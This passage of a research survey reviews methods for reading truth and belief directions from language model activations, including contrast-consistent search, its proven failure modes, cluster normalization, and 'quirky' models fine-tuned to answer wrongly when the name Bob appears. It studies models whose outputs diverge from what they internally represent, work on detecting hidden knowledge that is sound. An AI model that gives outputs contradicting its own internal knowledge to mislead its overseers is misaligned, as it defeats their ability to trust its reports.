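A successful truth direction shows that a model computes a property that true statements on different topics share and false ones lack. If intervening along the direction also changes the model's verdicts, the model uses something along that direction when it judges statements. But the shared property need not be truth. Results on negated statements and improbable truths give good reason to reject plausibility as the shared property in the cases tested, but they are weaker evidence against two other candidates.

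One possibility is that the direction tracks common opinion instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark say that their statements can't distinguish "true" from "widely believed" or "believed by educated people", because the statements are uncontroversial, such as where Baghdad is. This is the human simulator problem again, since a direction that tracks what people would say fits every label that people supply.

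Statements that many people get wrong are more informative. TruthfulQA is a collection of questions designed around common misconceptions, and Vicidomini's axis separated its true and false answers with an AUROC of only 0.656. This low score could mean that the axis followed opinion or that the small model didn't know the right answers. Because experts can check the answers, TruthfulQA can't show what a direction would track where nobody knows the truth. Label-free methods try to avoid learning people's mistakes by not using their judgements.

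A probe may instead track whether a statement agrees with the prompt. A model that reads a story in which Paris is the capital of Italy has to represent both what is true in the story and what is true in the world. Poulis and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schouten and others, who found that putting a premise before a statement can shift a probe's output for that statement. This may be reasonable when the premise is real evidence, since beliefs should respond to evidence. It's a problem if the premise is false and the model has adopted it only for the conversation, because the probe would then reflect what the prompt implies rather than what the model would otherwise treat as true. To distinguish agreement with the prompt from agreement with the model's stored knowledge, researchers need statements on which the two differ, with a separate label for each.

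## Finding beliefs without labels

A probe trained on human labels can learn the labellers' mistakes, so training can favour a human simulator, which predicts what people would say, over a truthful reading. When a model knows more than the people checking it, nobody can supply the right labels.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) measured how inaccurate human labels can be on a task where language models do much better than people. Labels from five annotators were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test questions. A method that used no human labels reached 80% accuracy, as high as training on correct labels.

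Label-free methods rely on general facts about truth. For example, we know that a statement and its negation can't both be true, even when we don't know which one is. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses this fact to find a truth direction.

### How contrast-consistent search works

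CCS starts with yes-or-no questions and answers each one both ways. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes", written $x^+$, and "Are cats mammals? No", written $x^-$. Exactly one member of this contrast pair is true, but the researcher doesn't have to know which. The language model processes both texts, and the researcher records the model's activation at the last token of each.

The two activations also differ simply because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No", and the second is 1 if the completed text is true and −1 if it is false. A question whose answer is yes gives (5, 1) and (−5, −1), and a question whose answer is no gives (5, −1) and (−5, 1). A probe that read the first number would give opposite results for the two texts in every pair, as a truth probe should, but it would only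 be detecting the last word.

Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". In the example, the averages are (5, 0) and (−5, 0). After subtraction, the first question's activations are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the second's are (0, −1) and (0, 1). Only the second number, which tracks truth, still varies.

This works because half of the answers are yes. If every answer were yes, the average "Yes" activation would be (5, 1), and subtracting it would remove truth along with the last word. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* notes that Burns and colleagues used only balanced data, and shows that CCS performs worse on imbalanced data. A researcher without labels can't easily check the balance, so the method still depends on some knowledge of the answers.

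A linear probe then converts each normalised activation into a probability that the text is true. CCS adjusts the probe to make two losses small:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p(x^+) - \left(1 - p(x^-)\right)\right]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence loss is small when at least one of them is close to 0.

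| $p(x^+)$ and $p(x^-)$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

CCS needs both losses because a probe could minimise the consistency loss by giving every text a probability of 0.5, or the confidence loss by giving every text a probability of 0. Burns and colleagues minimised the sum of the two losses, averaged over all pairs, from ten random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest loss.

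To answer a new question, CCS averages the two pieces of evidence for "yes":

$$\tilde{p} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p(x^+) + \left(1 - p(x^-)\right)\right]$$

Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 give 0.75, so the answer is yes.

CCS sorts texts into two groups without establishing which group is true, because changing 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.1 and 0.9 for every question leaves the loss the same. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities against the correct labels and reported the better score. They also describe a way to identify the true group without labels. If "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are reptiles" land in different groups, one is true and the other is false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The group that contains the joined statement is the false one. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky et al., 2023) used the logic of "and" in this way to make CCS fully unsupervised.

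### What it found in the models of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, with tasks such as judging film reviews, sorting texts by topic and answering questions about a passage. They compared it with calibrated prompting, which picks the answer to which the model assigns more probability, after shifting the threshold so that each answer is chosen half the time. They used a linear probe trained on labels as a ceiling. The table gives accuracy in percent.

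| Model | Calibrated prompting | CCS | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The averages leave out a sixth model, T0, because its training had covered nine of the ten datasets. Most of CCS's advantage over prompting comes from T5, and the advantage averages less than two points on the other four models. These models date from 2019 to 2021 and answer questions much less reliably than current ones, so the comparison with prompting is weak evidence about today's systems. The gap between CCS and the labelled probe is more informative because it shows that the activations held a good deal of information that CCS missed.

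The accuracy of CCS varied about half as much as that of prompting when the researchers reworded a question. CCS also transferred between tasks. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly higher than probes trained on each dataset separately.

The result that drew the most interest in connection with honesty involved misleading prompts. Burns and colleagues placed absurd questions and answers before the real question, including an answer that the 1992 Olympics were held on the moon. They hoped that a model would imitate the bad answers while still representing the right ones. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's calibrated answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

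Only UnifiedQA's answers lost this much accuracy, and a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect. The researchers acknowledge that the prefix may have lowered accuracy simply because it was unlike the model's usual input. The result also depended on where they took the activations. CCS accuracy was stable on UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the question, but on the decoder, which writes the answer, it fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as the accuracy of the answers. So the experiment shows that a probe can stay accurate when a model's output gets worse, but it doesn't test lying.

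Results with DeBERTa also suggest that CCS does more than copy the model's output. Burns and colleagues used a version trained only to fill in missing words. They put the candidate label in the middle of the text, where the model's last output should carry little information about it. On Amazon reviews, CCS still reached 93.7% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for the best answer they could extract from the output.

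### Any yes-or-no feature fits

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that almost any feature can satisfy the consistency conditions. Burns and colleagues had argued that few features in a language model besides truth would satisfy them.

Their argument takes any rule $h$ that assigns 1 or 0 to each question and builds a probe from it:

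$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$$

The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is also zero. The averaged answer is $h(q)$. Since the loss can't go below zero, no probe can have a lower loss than this one, whatever the rule.

The table applies this to four questions and three rules. Each cell gives $p(x^+)$ and $p(x^-)$.

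| Question | Is the answer yes? | Does it mention an animal? | Did a coin land heads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is Paris in France? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Are dogs reptiles? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Average CCS loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answers | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

There are 16 ways to answer four yes-or-no questions, and all 16 have a loss of zero, so the loss can't be used to tell which set of answers is correct.

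Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second result for imperfect ones. Replacing both probabilities in a pair with 1 minus their value reverses the answer to that question. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency loss is 0.01 both before and after. The original confidence loss changes because it rewards only values near 0, so the researchers replaced it with a version that treats values near 0 and 1 alike. With that version, reversing the answers to any chosen questions leaves the loss unchanged, so any probe can be turned into another that gives any set of answers with the same loss.

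The proofs show that such probes exist as functions, not that a linear probe could express them or that training would find them. For example, no probe could read a coin toss that left no trace in the activations. The feature a probe finds depends on which features the model represents, how prominent they are, and details such as the prompt and the probe's starting point. Truth could be the most prominent feature, but CCS's loss gives no reason to expect this.

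### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues then tested what CCS finds, mainly with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The first task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They then added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. CCS accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, while many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. The 50 probes differed only in their random starting points, but some separated the two words and others didn't.

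Nobody would add such words to a real dataset, so the next experiment used a character's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and stated after each review whether she thought it was positive or negative, which was chosen at random. The label-free methods accurately predicted Alice's view but not the sentiment of the reviews. The same happened with T5. With a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times before it had a clear effect.

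Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word that completed the prompt, rather than what Alice believed. For example, the words match if she "thinks it is positive" and the text ends in "positive". The experiment still shows that CCS missed the intended answer, but it is weak evidence that the probe had found a simulated character's beliefs.

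The results of a third experiment are harder to explain by word matching. The model had to choose the topic of a text, and the prompt included worked examples answered by Alice. In the modified version, she gave wrong answers whenever the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The model had to work out her answer to the final question. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but performed well on other topics. Two simpler label-free methods mostly stayed accurate, although the activations separated in a way that reflected Alice's opinion.

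Ordinary changes in prompt wording also affected the label-free methods. On TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, they did poorly with a plain prompt and better when the prompt asked for literal, carefully researched answers, whether or not it attributed them to a fictional Professor Smith. A researcher without labels wouldn't know which of these prompts to trust. The labelled probe worked well in all the experiments, so the label-free methods failed because of how they chose a direction, not because the information was missing.

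### Contrast pairs do much of the work

If the CCS loss doesn't identify truth, something else must explain why CCS works on ordinary datasets. Burns and colleagues' own results suggest an explanation. For each question, they took the difference between the two normalised activations, then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most. PCA uses no rule about probabilities, yet it averaged 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS.

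Building the pairs removes most of the features the probe could pick up instead of truth. The two texts share a question, topic and style, so subtracting one activation from the other largely cancels these out. Normalisation removes the average effect of "Yes" and "No". In an ordinary dataset, truth is a large part of what remains. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA agreed on individual questions more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. They take this as a sign that the consistency condition contributes little.

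The two methods are closely related mathematically. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the positions of the two normalised activations along some direction. Both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y) = E(X^2) + E(Y^2) - 2E(XY)$$

The first two terms are large when the activations lie far from the middle, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when the two activations lie on opposite sides of the middle, which corresponds to consistency. PCA therefore favours much the same directions as the CCS loss, as *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) shows.

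This relationship also suggests a more stable method. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) argue that what matters is how consistent a direction is relative to its other variation. They rewrite CCS as an eigenproblem, a standard calculation that finds the best directions without a random starting point. The method performs about as well as CCS and always gives the same result on the same data. This removes the split between probes that find "Banana" and probes that don't, but it doesn't guarantee that the method finds a truth direction.

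Contrast pairs also require some human judgement. Although researchers don't have to label individual answers, they must choose the questions and decide what counts as a question with a definite answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that even CCS needs datasets with clear positive and negative cases.

### Removing distractions by clustering

Laurito and colleagues explain how "Banana" can still affect the activations after normalisation, even though it appears in both texts of a pair. Suppose that, along one direction, "Yes" and "No" have a stronger effect in prompts that end in "Banana". Their activations are 3 and −3 in those prompts, and 1 and −1 in prompts that end in "Shed". The averages over all prompts are 2 for "Yes" and −2 for "No". Normalisation subtracts these averages, so the banana pairs become 1 and −1, and the shed pairs become −1 and 1. Each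 pair now contains opposite values, as CCS requires, but their order depends only on which word was added.

Their remedy, cluster normalization, subtracts separate averages for each kind of prompt. In the example, the averages are 3 and −3 for banana prompts and 1 and −1 for shed prompts, so every activation becomes 0, which removes the distraction. The researcher doesn't have to know about the bananas, because a clustering algorithm finds the groups. The method first averages the two activations in each pair, which cancels most of what depends on whether a text is true. The algorithm groups the pairs by what remains, and the method then normalises each group separately before training the probe.

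Laurito and colleagues tested this mainly on Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy. The last two rows are for a dataset of true and false claims with no added distraction, one with a plain prompt and one with the Professor Smith prompt.

| Test | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
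| Alice's stated opinion | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Claims, plain prompt | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Claims, Professor Smith | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Clustering removed much of the damage from random words. It also helped CCS with Alice's stated opinion, but barely helped PCA. It made no difference to the effect of Professor Smith, which doesn't vary between the questions in a dataset. Laurito and colleagues say their method does not separate a model's own knowledge from knowledge it simulates.

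Their experiments also suggest that the original problem is somewhat less severe. With ordinary normalisation, only a few probes on Mistral-7B followed Alice's stated opinion, even though average accuracy on the reviews was close to guessing. Her opinion often affected the results on other models, but less than Farquhar and colleagues had found. On three models, Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result in which Alice answered wrongly about companies.

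Alice's opinions were random, which made the test easier for clustering. If she were always right, the group of reviews she called positive would all be positive, and subtracting the group's average would remove the sentiment as well, just as it does when every answer in a dataset is yes. Features that closely follow the truth, such as an expert's view, are harder to remove safely than random words.

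People may also be unable to notice which features compete with truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) lists this among the main challenges for label-free methods and tests them on datasets that contain such features. The problem also affects methods that don't use probes. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* searches for a logically consistent set of labels that the model can predict from one another. When the researchers defined good poems as those that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because the model had no reason to connect a poem's quality with the sun.

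### Checking a statement against its opposite

Ordinary CCS compares two answers to one question. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) also compares the answers to two opposed statements. In one pair, the safe statement is "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and the harmful one is "Women are too emotional to lead". Completing each statement with "Yes" and with "No" gives four texts. A probe that treats the statements as opposites should assign about the same probability to the safe statement completed with "Yes" as to the harmful one completed with "No".

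Polarity-aware CCS measures this in two ways. Write $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the probabilities after the safe statement and $\bar{p}^+$ and $\bar{p}^-$ for those after the harmful one. The contradiction index is

$$CI = p^+\,\bar{p}^+ + p^-\,\bar{p}^-$$

and is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. The other measure, polar consistency, is

$$PC = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p^+ - \bar{p}^-)^2 + (p^- - \bar{p}^+)^2\right]\cdot s$$

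where $s$ is 1 if the "Yes" and "No" texts favour the same statement and −1 if they favour different ones. Despite its name, a value close to zero is best.

Sadiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a probe that gives probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08 for a safe statement and 0.11 and 0.89 for a harmful one. Its contradiction index is 0.17 and its polar consistency is 0.001, both good scores. A second probe gives 0.14 and 0.86 for the safe statement and 0.91 and 0.09 for the harmful one. It accepts the harmful statement, yet its scores are almost as good, at 0.20 and 0.003. The measures can therefore show that a probe separates the two sides, but not which side a model takes.

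The researchers applied the measures to 16 models. In those with at least 2 billion parameters, the probe separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of layers, compared with 1.6% of layers in the smaller models. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which changed the contradiction index by 0.322 on average in the larger models. Using rephrased pairs instead of negated ones changed it by 0.073. The probes evidently respond to the meaning of "not" to some degree.

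The researchers say they aim to check a probe's consistency, not to improve its accuracy, so polarity-aware CCS is useful for rejecting a bad probe. It is weaker as evidence of belief. Harmful and safe statements differ in tone and social acceptability as well as in truth, so a direction that tracked what polite people say could pass the same test.

### Models that answer differently for Bob

To test whether a probe reads knowledge that a model doesn't express, researchers need cases where the model's output is wrong and they know the correct answer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created such cases in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by fine-tuning eight base models on each of twelve datasets. The resulting 96 "quirky" models answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and make systematic errors when "Bob" does.

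Bob's errors follow a rule instead of reversing the truth. For Bob, the model says a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of the prime meridian, so Bob's answer for Sydney is yes. In addition problems, Bob accepts a result if its first digit is one too high. Some prompts explicitly ask what Bob thinks, which arguably makes his answer the right one. The models therefore test whether facts remain readable when the output follows another rule, rather than whether a probe detects lying.

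Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that a probe recovered:

$$PGR = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor is a probe trained to give Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is a probe trained on correct answers for Alice's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on labeled contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between them. So a probe could usually still read the correct answer while the model was giving Bob's answer.

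In a harder test, probes were trained on Alice's easiest questions and applied to Bob's hardest. This imitates a situation where people can check easy answers but need the model's knowledge for hard ones. The floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87, and the best probe reached 0.79. The table shows the average share of the gap that each method recovered. The last column covers label-free probes trained on all the data, which used Alice's labels only to choose the sign.

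| Method | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% | n/a |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 72% | n/a |
| Difference in means | 69% | n/a |
| Logistic regression | 68% | n/a |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 54% | 36% |

All of these probes transferred to some extent, but those trained with labels did better. The last column shows that adding hard questions nobody can label made the label-free methods much worse. This result is more damaging to those methods because learning from such questions was supposed to be their advantage. Mallen and colleagues conclude that CCS and PCA gain nothing directly from being unsupervised.

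They also depended on uniform prompts. When Mallen and colleagues mixed many different wordings for Mistral-7B, the share of the gap that CCS recovered fell from 67% to zero, while the share for logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. When every prompt ended with the question of whether the statement was factually correct, CCS again recovered 52% of the gap.

One advantage of CCS and PCA was that probes that worked on Alice's prompts usually worked on Bob's too. In later layers, some labelled probes that were very accurate on Alice's prompts switched to Bob's answers when Bob's name appeared. These probes had learned to predict the model's output, which can't be distinguished from the truth in Alice's prompts alone. Mallen and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing the earliest layer whose labelled probe was nearly as accurate as the best one.

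This transfer may be less surprising than it seems. Mallen and colleagues cite a finding by Roger that probes with random weights can score well once someone picks the better sign, and their own random probes were sometimes reasonably accurate. The fine-tuning may also have left the truth unusually easy to recover, since it changed only a small part of each model. The share recovered by the best method was 69% with full fine-tuning and 76% with the lighter training on the same models. A model that had learned to give false answers throughout its training might not keep the truth in such an accessible form.

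Mallen and colleagues also tried flagging suspicious answers without deciding which answers were right. They recorded the probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new case departed from that pattern. With the best probes, this distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. The detector may partly respond to an unfamiliar name, but the name can't fully explain the result, because the detector did worse on datasets where the models had barely learned Bob's errors.

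### What could single out the model's own belief?

Contrast pairs, clustering and polarity checks each rule out some wrong directions, but none of them distinguishes a model's own beliefs from its representations of someone else's.

Adding more logical constraints won't help much, because a character's beliefs can obey the laws of probability too. Requiring that "A and B" is never more probable than "A", for example, would rule out the banana direction. But Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to simulate characters with coherent beliefs, and a direction that tracked those beliefs would pass every test of coherence. They also discuss the hope, which they attribute to Burns, that a model has only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them all and pick out the right one. They doubt this because internet text is easier to predict with separate features for the beliefs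 of different political groups, cultures and famous people.

A more useful constraint is that the answer should stay the same when only the speaker changes. For a question $q$ in two contexts $c$ and $c'$, this could take the form of an extra loss:

$$L_{\text{context}} = \left[\tilde{p}(q, c) - \tilde{p}(q, c')\right]^2$$

Suppose the same review appears twice, once with Alice calling it positive and once with Alice calling it negative. A direction that follows Alice gives 1 and then 0, so its loss is 1, while a direction that follows the review gives the same answer both times and has a loss of 0. The quirky models are some evidence that language models have directions of the second kind. Mallen and colleagues propose looking for a method that learns from labels but, like CCS and PCA, favors answers that don't depend on context.

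The contexts would have to be chosen carefully, because a prompt can also supply real evidence, which should change the answer. There may also be situations where no suitable direction exists. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that CCS usually beat guessing when there was no preceding text, but usually did worse than guessing on questions related to a long conversation. Even on general facts, CCS wasn't reliably accurate after such a conversation.

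Common opinion would also pass the test, because what most people believe doesn't depend on whether Alice or Bob is speaking. To separate it from the model's own belief, researchers would have to look at how the model uses each. If a direction represents Alice's opinion, changing it should alter what the model writes for Alice and little else. If it represents the model's own belief, changing it should alter the model's answers for many speakers and also its performance on tasks where success depends on the facts, such as writing a program that has to run. The model can't rely on common opinion for such a task when that opinion is wrong. Testing this requires interventions on the model, whereas CCS and its successors use only the probe's own outputs.

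## Tests of whether a decoded direction is a belief

A direction that separates true statements from false ones may actually reflect common opinion, one character's opinion or the wording of a sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two probing methods by adding the word "not" to sentences, a change that should be easy to handle.

### What "not" did to two methods

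Azaria and Mitchell's method trains an MLP on labelled statements. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt it for LLaMA-30B, a model with 60 layers, using activations from layers 52, 56 and 60. They trained the probes on statements about several topics and tested them on a topic left out of training. They also negated some of the test statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracy across the three layers.

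| Topic left out | Affirmative statements | Negated statements | Negated, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Five of the six probes trained on affirmative statements did worse than chance on the negated ones. For the last column, the training data also included the affirmative versions of the test statements and negated statements on the other topic. A probe that had learned that "The earth orbits the sun" is true should then have classified its negation easily, but accuracy rose only slightly above chance.

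The other method was CCS, which searches without labels for a direction consistent with the logic of negation. Levinstein and Herrmann built each contrast pair from a sentence and its negation. The probes reached very low losses (0.003 to 0.013) but only 50% to 57% accuracy. In the last layer, their average output was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, so they had mostly learned to detect the word "not".

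Normalisation should have hidden this difference, but it only matches the two groups' averages and spreads, so the groups can still differ in other ways. The black and white points in the F5 example have the same average and spread, yet a nonlinear probe can separate them. The published results came from small MLPs, which are nonlinear. But Levinstein and Herrmann report similar results with the other probes they tried, so nonlinearity may not be the whole explanation.

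Later work largely fixed the first failure for simple statements. Bürger and colleagues trained on both affirmative and negated statements, and Poulis and colleagues read a newer model from its middle layers onward. The problem with CCS is harder to fix because, as Farquhar and colleagues proved, a low loss doesn't show that a probe has found truth.

### Why better training data may not be enough

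Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that labelled probes have a problem that more examples of negation can't solve. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, so they have to leave out claims such as "France is hexagonal" or "If the minimum wage is raised to $15 an hour, unemployment will increase". Among the statements that remain, truth coincides with many other properties, including being easy to verify online, socially acceptable to say and accepted by scientists.

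Adding statements that separate truth from another property helps only if they are labelled reliably, and the most useful statements are often ones people can't label. Labels that repeat people's mistakes would favour a probe that tracks opinion over one that tracks truth, as they would favour ARC's human simulator. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts included the claim that humans have five senses, which is common in textbooks but not clearly true. High accuracy on settled statements is therefore not enough to show that a probe has found truth.

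### Four conditions

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for treating a representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. The conditions are easiest to tell apart in cases where a representation meets three and fails the fourth.

Accuracy requires the decoded answers to be mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer. For example, a model might play a medieval physician throughout a conversation, and a direction might track what the physician thinks. His opinions are consistent, cover every subject and determine what the model writes. But the decoded answers include errors the model wouldn't make in its own voice, such as that the sun orbits the earth, so accuracy rules out the direction as the model's own belief.

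Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking only that beliefs be reasonable given the evidence, since a developer who controls the training data could teach a model almost any falsehood. Although beliefs can be false, they chose accuracy as the criterion because it is easier to test and because true beliefs help explain why a model performs well. Once a method works reliably on familiar questions, researchers can use it to look for false beliefs elsewhere.

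Coherence requires consistent answers across rephrasings, negations and combinations. If a model believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup. A direction that detects whether two things are associated can do well on the other conditions but fail this one. It can classify affirmative statements correctly on any subject and influence the model's answers, but it scores "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as equally true.

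Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. Suppose a model stores the truth of statements about cities along one direction and the truth of statements about numbers along the opposite direction. A separate probe could read each accurately, and the model could use both coherently. But neither probe would show a researcher how to read the model's beliefs about medicine. Herrmann and Levinstein say such a model would still track truth, but without a single representation of belief. They describe uniformity as a practical condition, which better tools might make easier to meet.

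*How well do truth probes generalise?* tested how well probes on Llama-2-13b-chat transfer to unfamiliar datasets, using different combinations of training dataset, algorithm and layer. Of these combinations, 36% recovered more than 80% of the accuracy of probes trained directly on the unfamiliar datasets, and the best recovered 92%. Some directions therefore transfer well, but most combinations recovered 80% or less, and a researcher needs labelled test data to find out which ones work.

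The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation as it would on a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier paper illustrates this with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. His nephew always forecasts correctly by predicting the opposite of whatever he says. The nephew's forecasts can be perfectly consistent and could cover every stock, and they depend entirely on information from the uncle. But they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he buys stocks according to his own forecasts.

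Herrmann and Levinstein describe an intervention that could test whether a model uses a decoded belief. Researchers give the model a prompt in which it's raining, you don't want to get wet, and you can bring an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. They then push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, which offers some protection, it has probably used the edited belief. A recommendation to bring the apple would be harder to interpret, because the edit might simply have damaged the model.

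The prompt in this test also includes a goal, staying dry. Without a goal, a researcher couldn't tell which answer should follow from the changed belief. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a system trying to tell the truth and a system trying to deceive would both do better with more accurate beliefs, but would behave very differently. A researcher can thus find a candidate belief without knowing a system's goals, but needs at least a task with a known aim to test whether the system uses that belief.

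### The world's truth and another speaker's opinion

A probe trained only for accuracy learns to match the world, even where the model is wrong. Suppose a model reads "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and wrongly treats it as true. Its activation might hold the numbers 61 and 74, and a third number, 1, that stands for "true". A probe that subtracts the second number from the first gets −13 and correctly classifies the statement as false. A probe that reads the third number reports what the model takes to be true, but scores lower on accuracy. The more mistakes the model makes, the more training favours the probe that does the subtraction.

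Coherence has a different weakness, which is that other speakers' opinions can be coherent too, as Farquhar and colleagues pointed out. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) gives an example in which a model reads that Anna believes a cup is blue, although it is really red. Anna would accept "The cup is blue" and reject "The cup is not blue", so a direction that follows her opinion passes the negation test.

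Linear probes can decode a story character's beliefs from a language model's activations. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained probes on individual attention heads to decode the beliefs of a story's protagonist and of an "oracle" who knows what really happened. Probes on many heads could decode the oracle's beliefs. Most heads gave no useful information about the protagonist's beliefs, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers decoded them with over 80% accuracy.

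Steele and colleagues found that models use the same slot to hold a value, such as "blue" or "red", for questions about Anna and questions about reality. The models keep the two kinds of content apart with a separate routing mechanism, which selects the value the question calls for. When the researchers moved the part of the activation that carried Anna's belief into a question about reality, or did the reverse, the answer shifted 87% to 95% of the way in three models, compared with a floor of 3%. The routing mechanism barely transferred between the two kinds of question, with an effect of at most 16%.

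So a probe could read the slot perfectly and still not show whether the colour is the real one or the one Anna believes is real. To find out, researchers would also have to decode the routing, or compare readings from stories in which Anna is right with readings from stories in which she is wrong.

### Testing the four conditions on language models

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four conditions to language models that generate text one token at a time. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the outputs of single attention heads and on the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which every layer adds its results.

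| Condition | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probes separating true from false statements | Strong in large models |
| Use | Moving activations along the probe's direction | Behaviour changed reliably |
| Coherence | Calibrated probes and tests across datasets | Moderate |
| Uniformity | Probes trained on diverse data | Truth directions consistent across domains |

A calibrated probe gives probabilities that match how often the statements are true, so about 80% of the statements it rates at 0.8 should be true. Mendozza and Søgaard found especially encouraging results in individual attention heads. They argue that language models can have beliefs under some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which identifies a belief by the basic role it plays in a system.

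This is the most direct evidence so far that one kind of representation can partly meet all four conditions. The result for coherence, which the 2023 probes failed badly, is the least secure. The result for uniformity depends on varied training data, which suggests that a probe trained on a narrow subject may still miss the common direction.

The evidence that the model uses the decoded direction is good but incomplete, because an edit that turned every "yes" into "no" would also change behaviour reliably. Changes in behaviour that fit the content of the edited belief, as in the umbrella example, would be stronger evidence.

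### Implanting a false fact

All these tests depend on the assumption that the model knows what is true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) instead chose false facts, tried to make a model believe them, and measured how deeply it believed them. The experimenter therefore knows what a correct reading should be, even though it differs from the truth.

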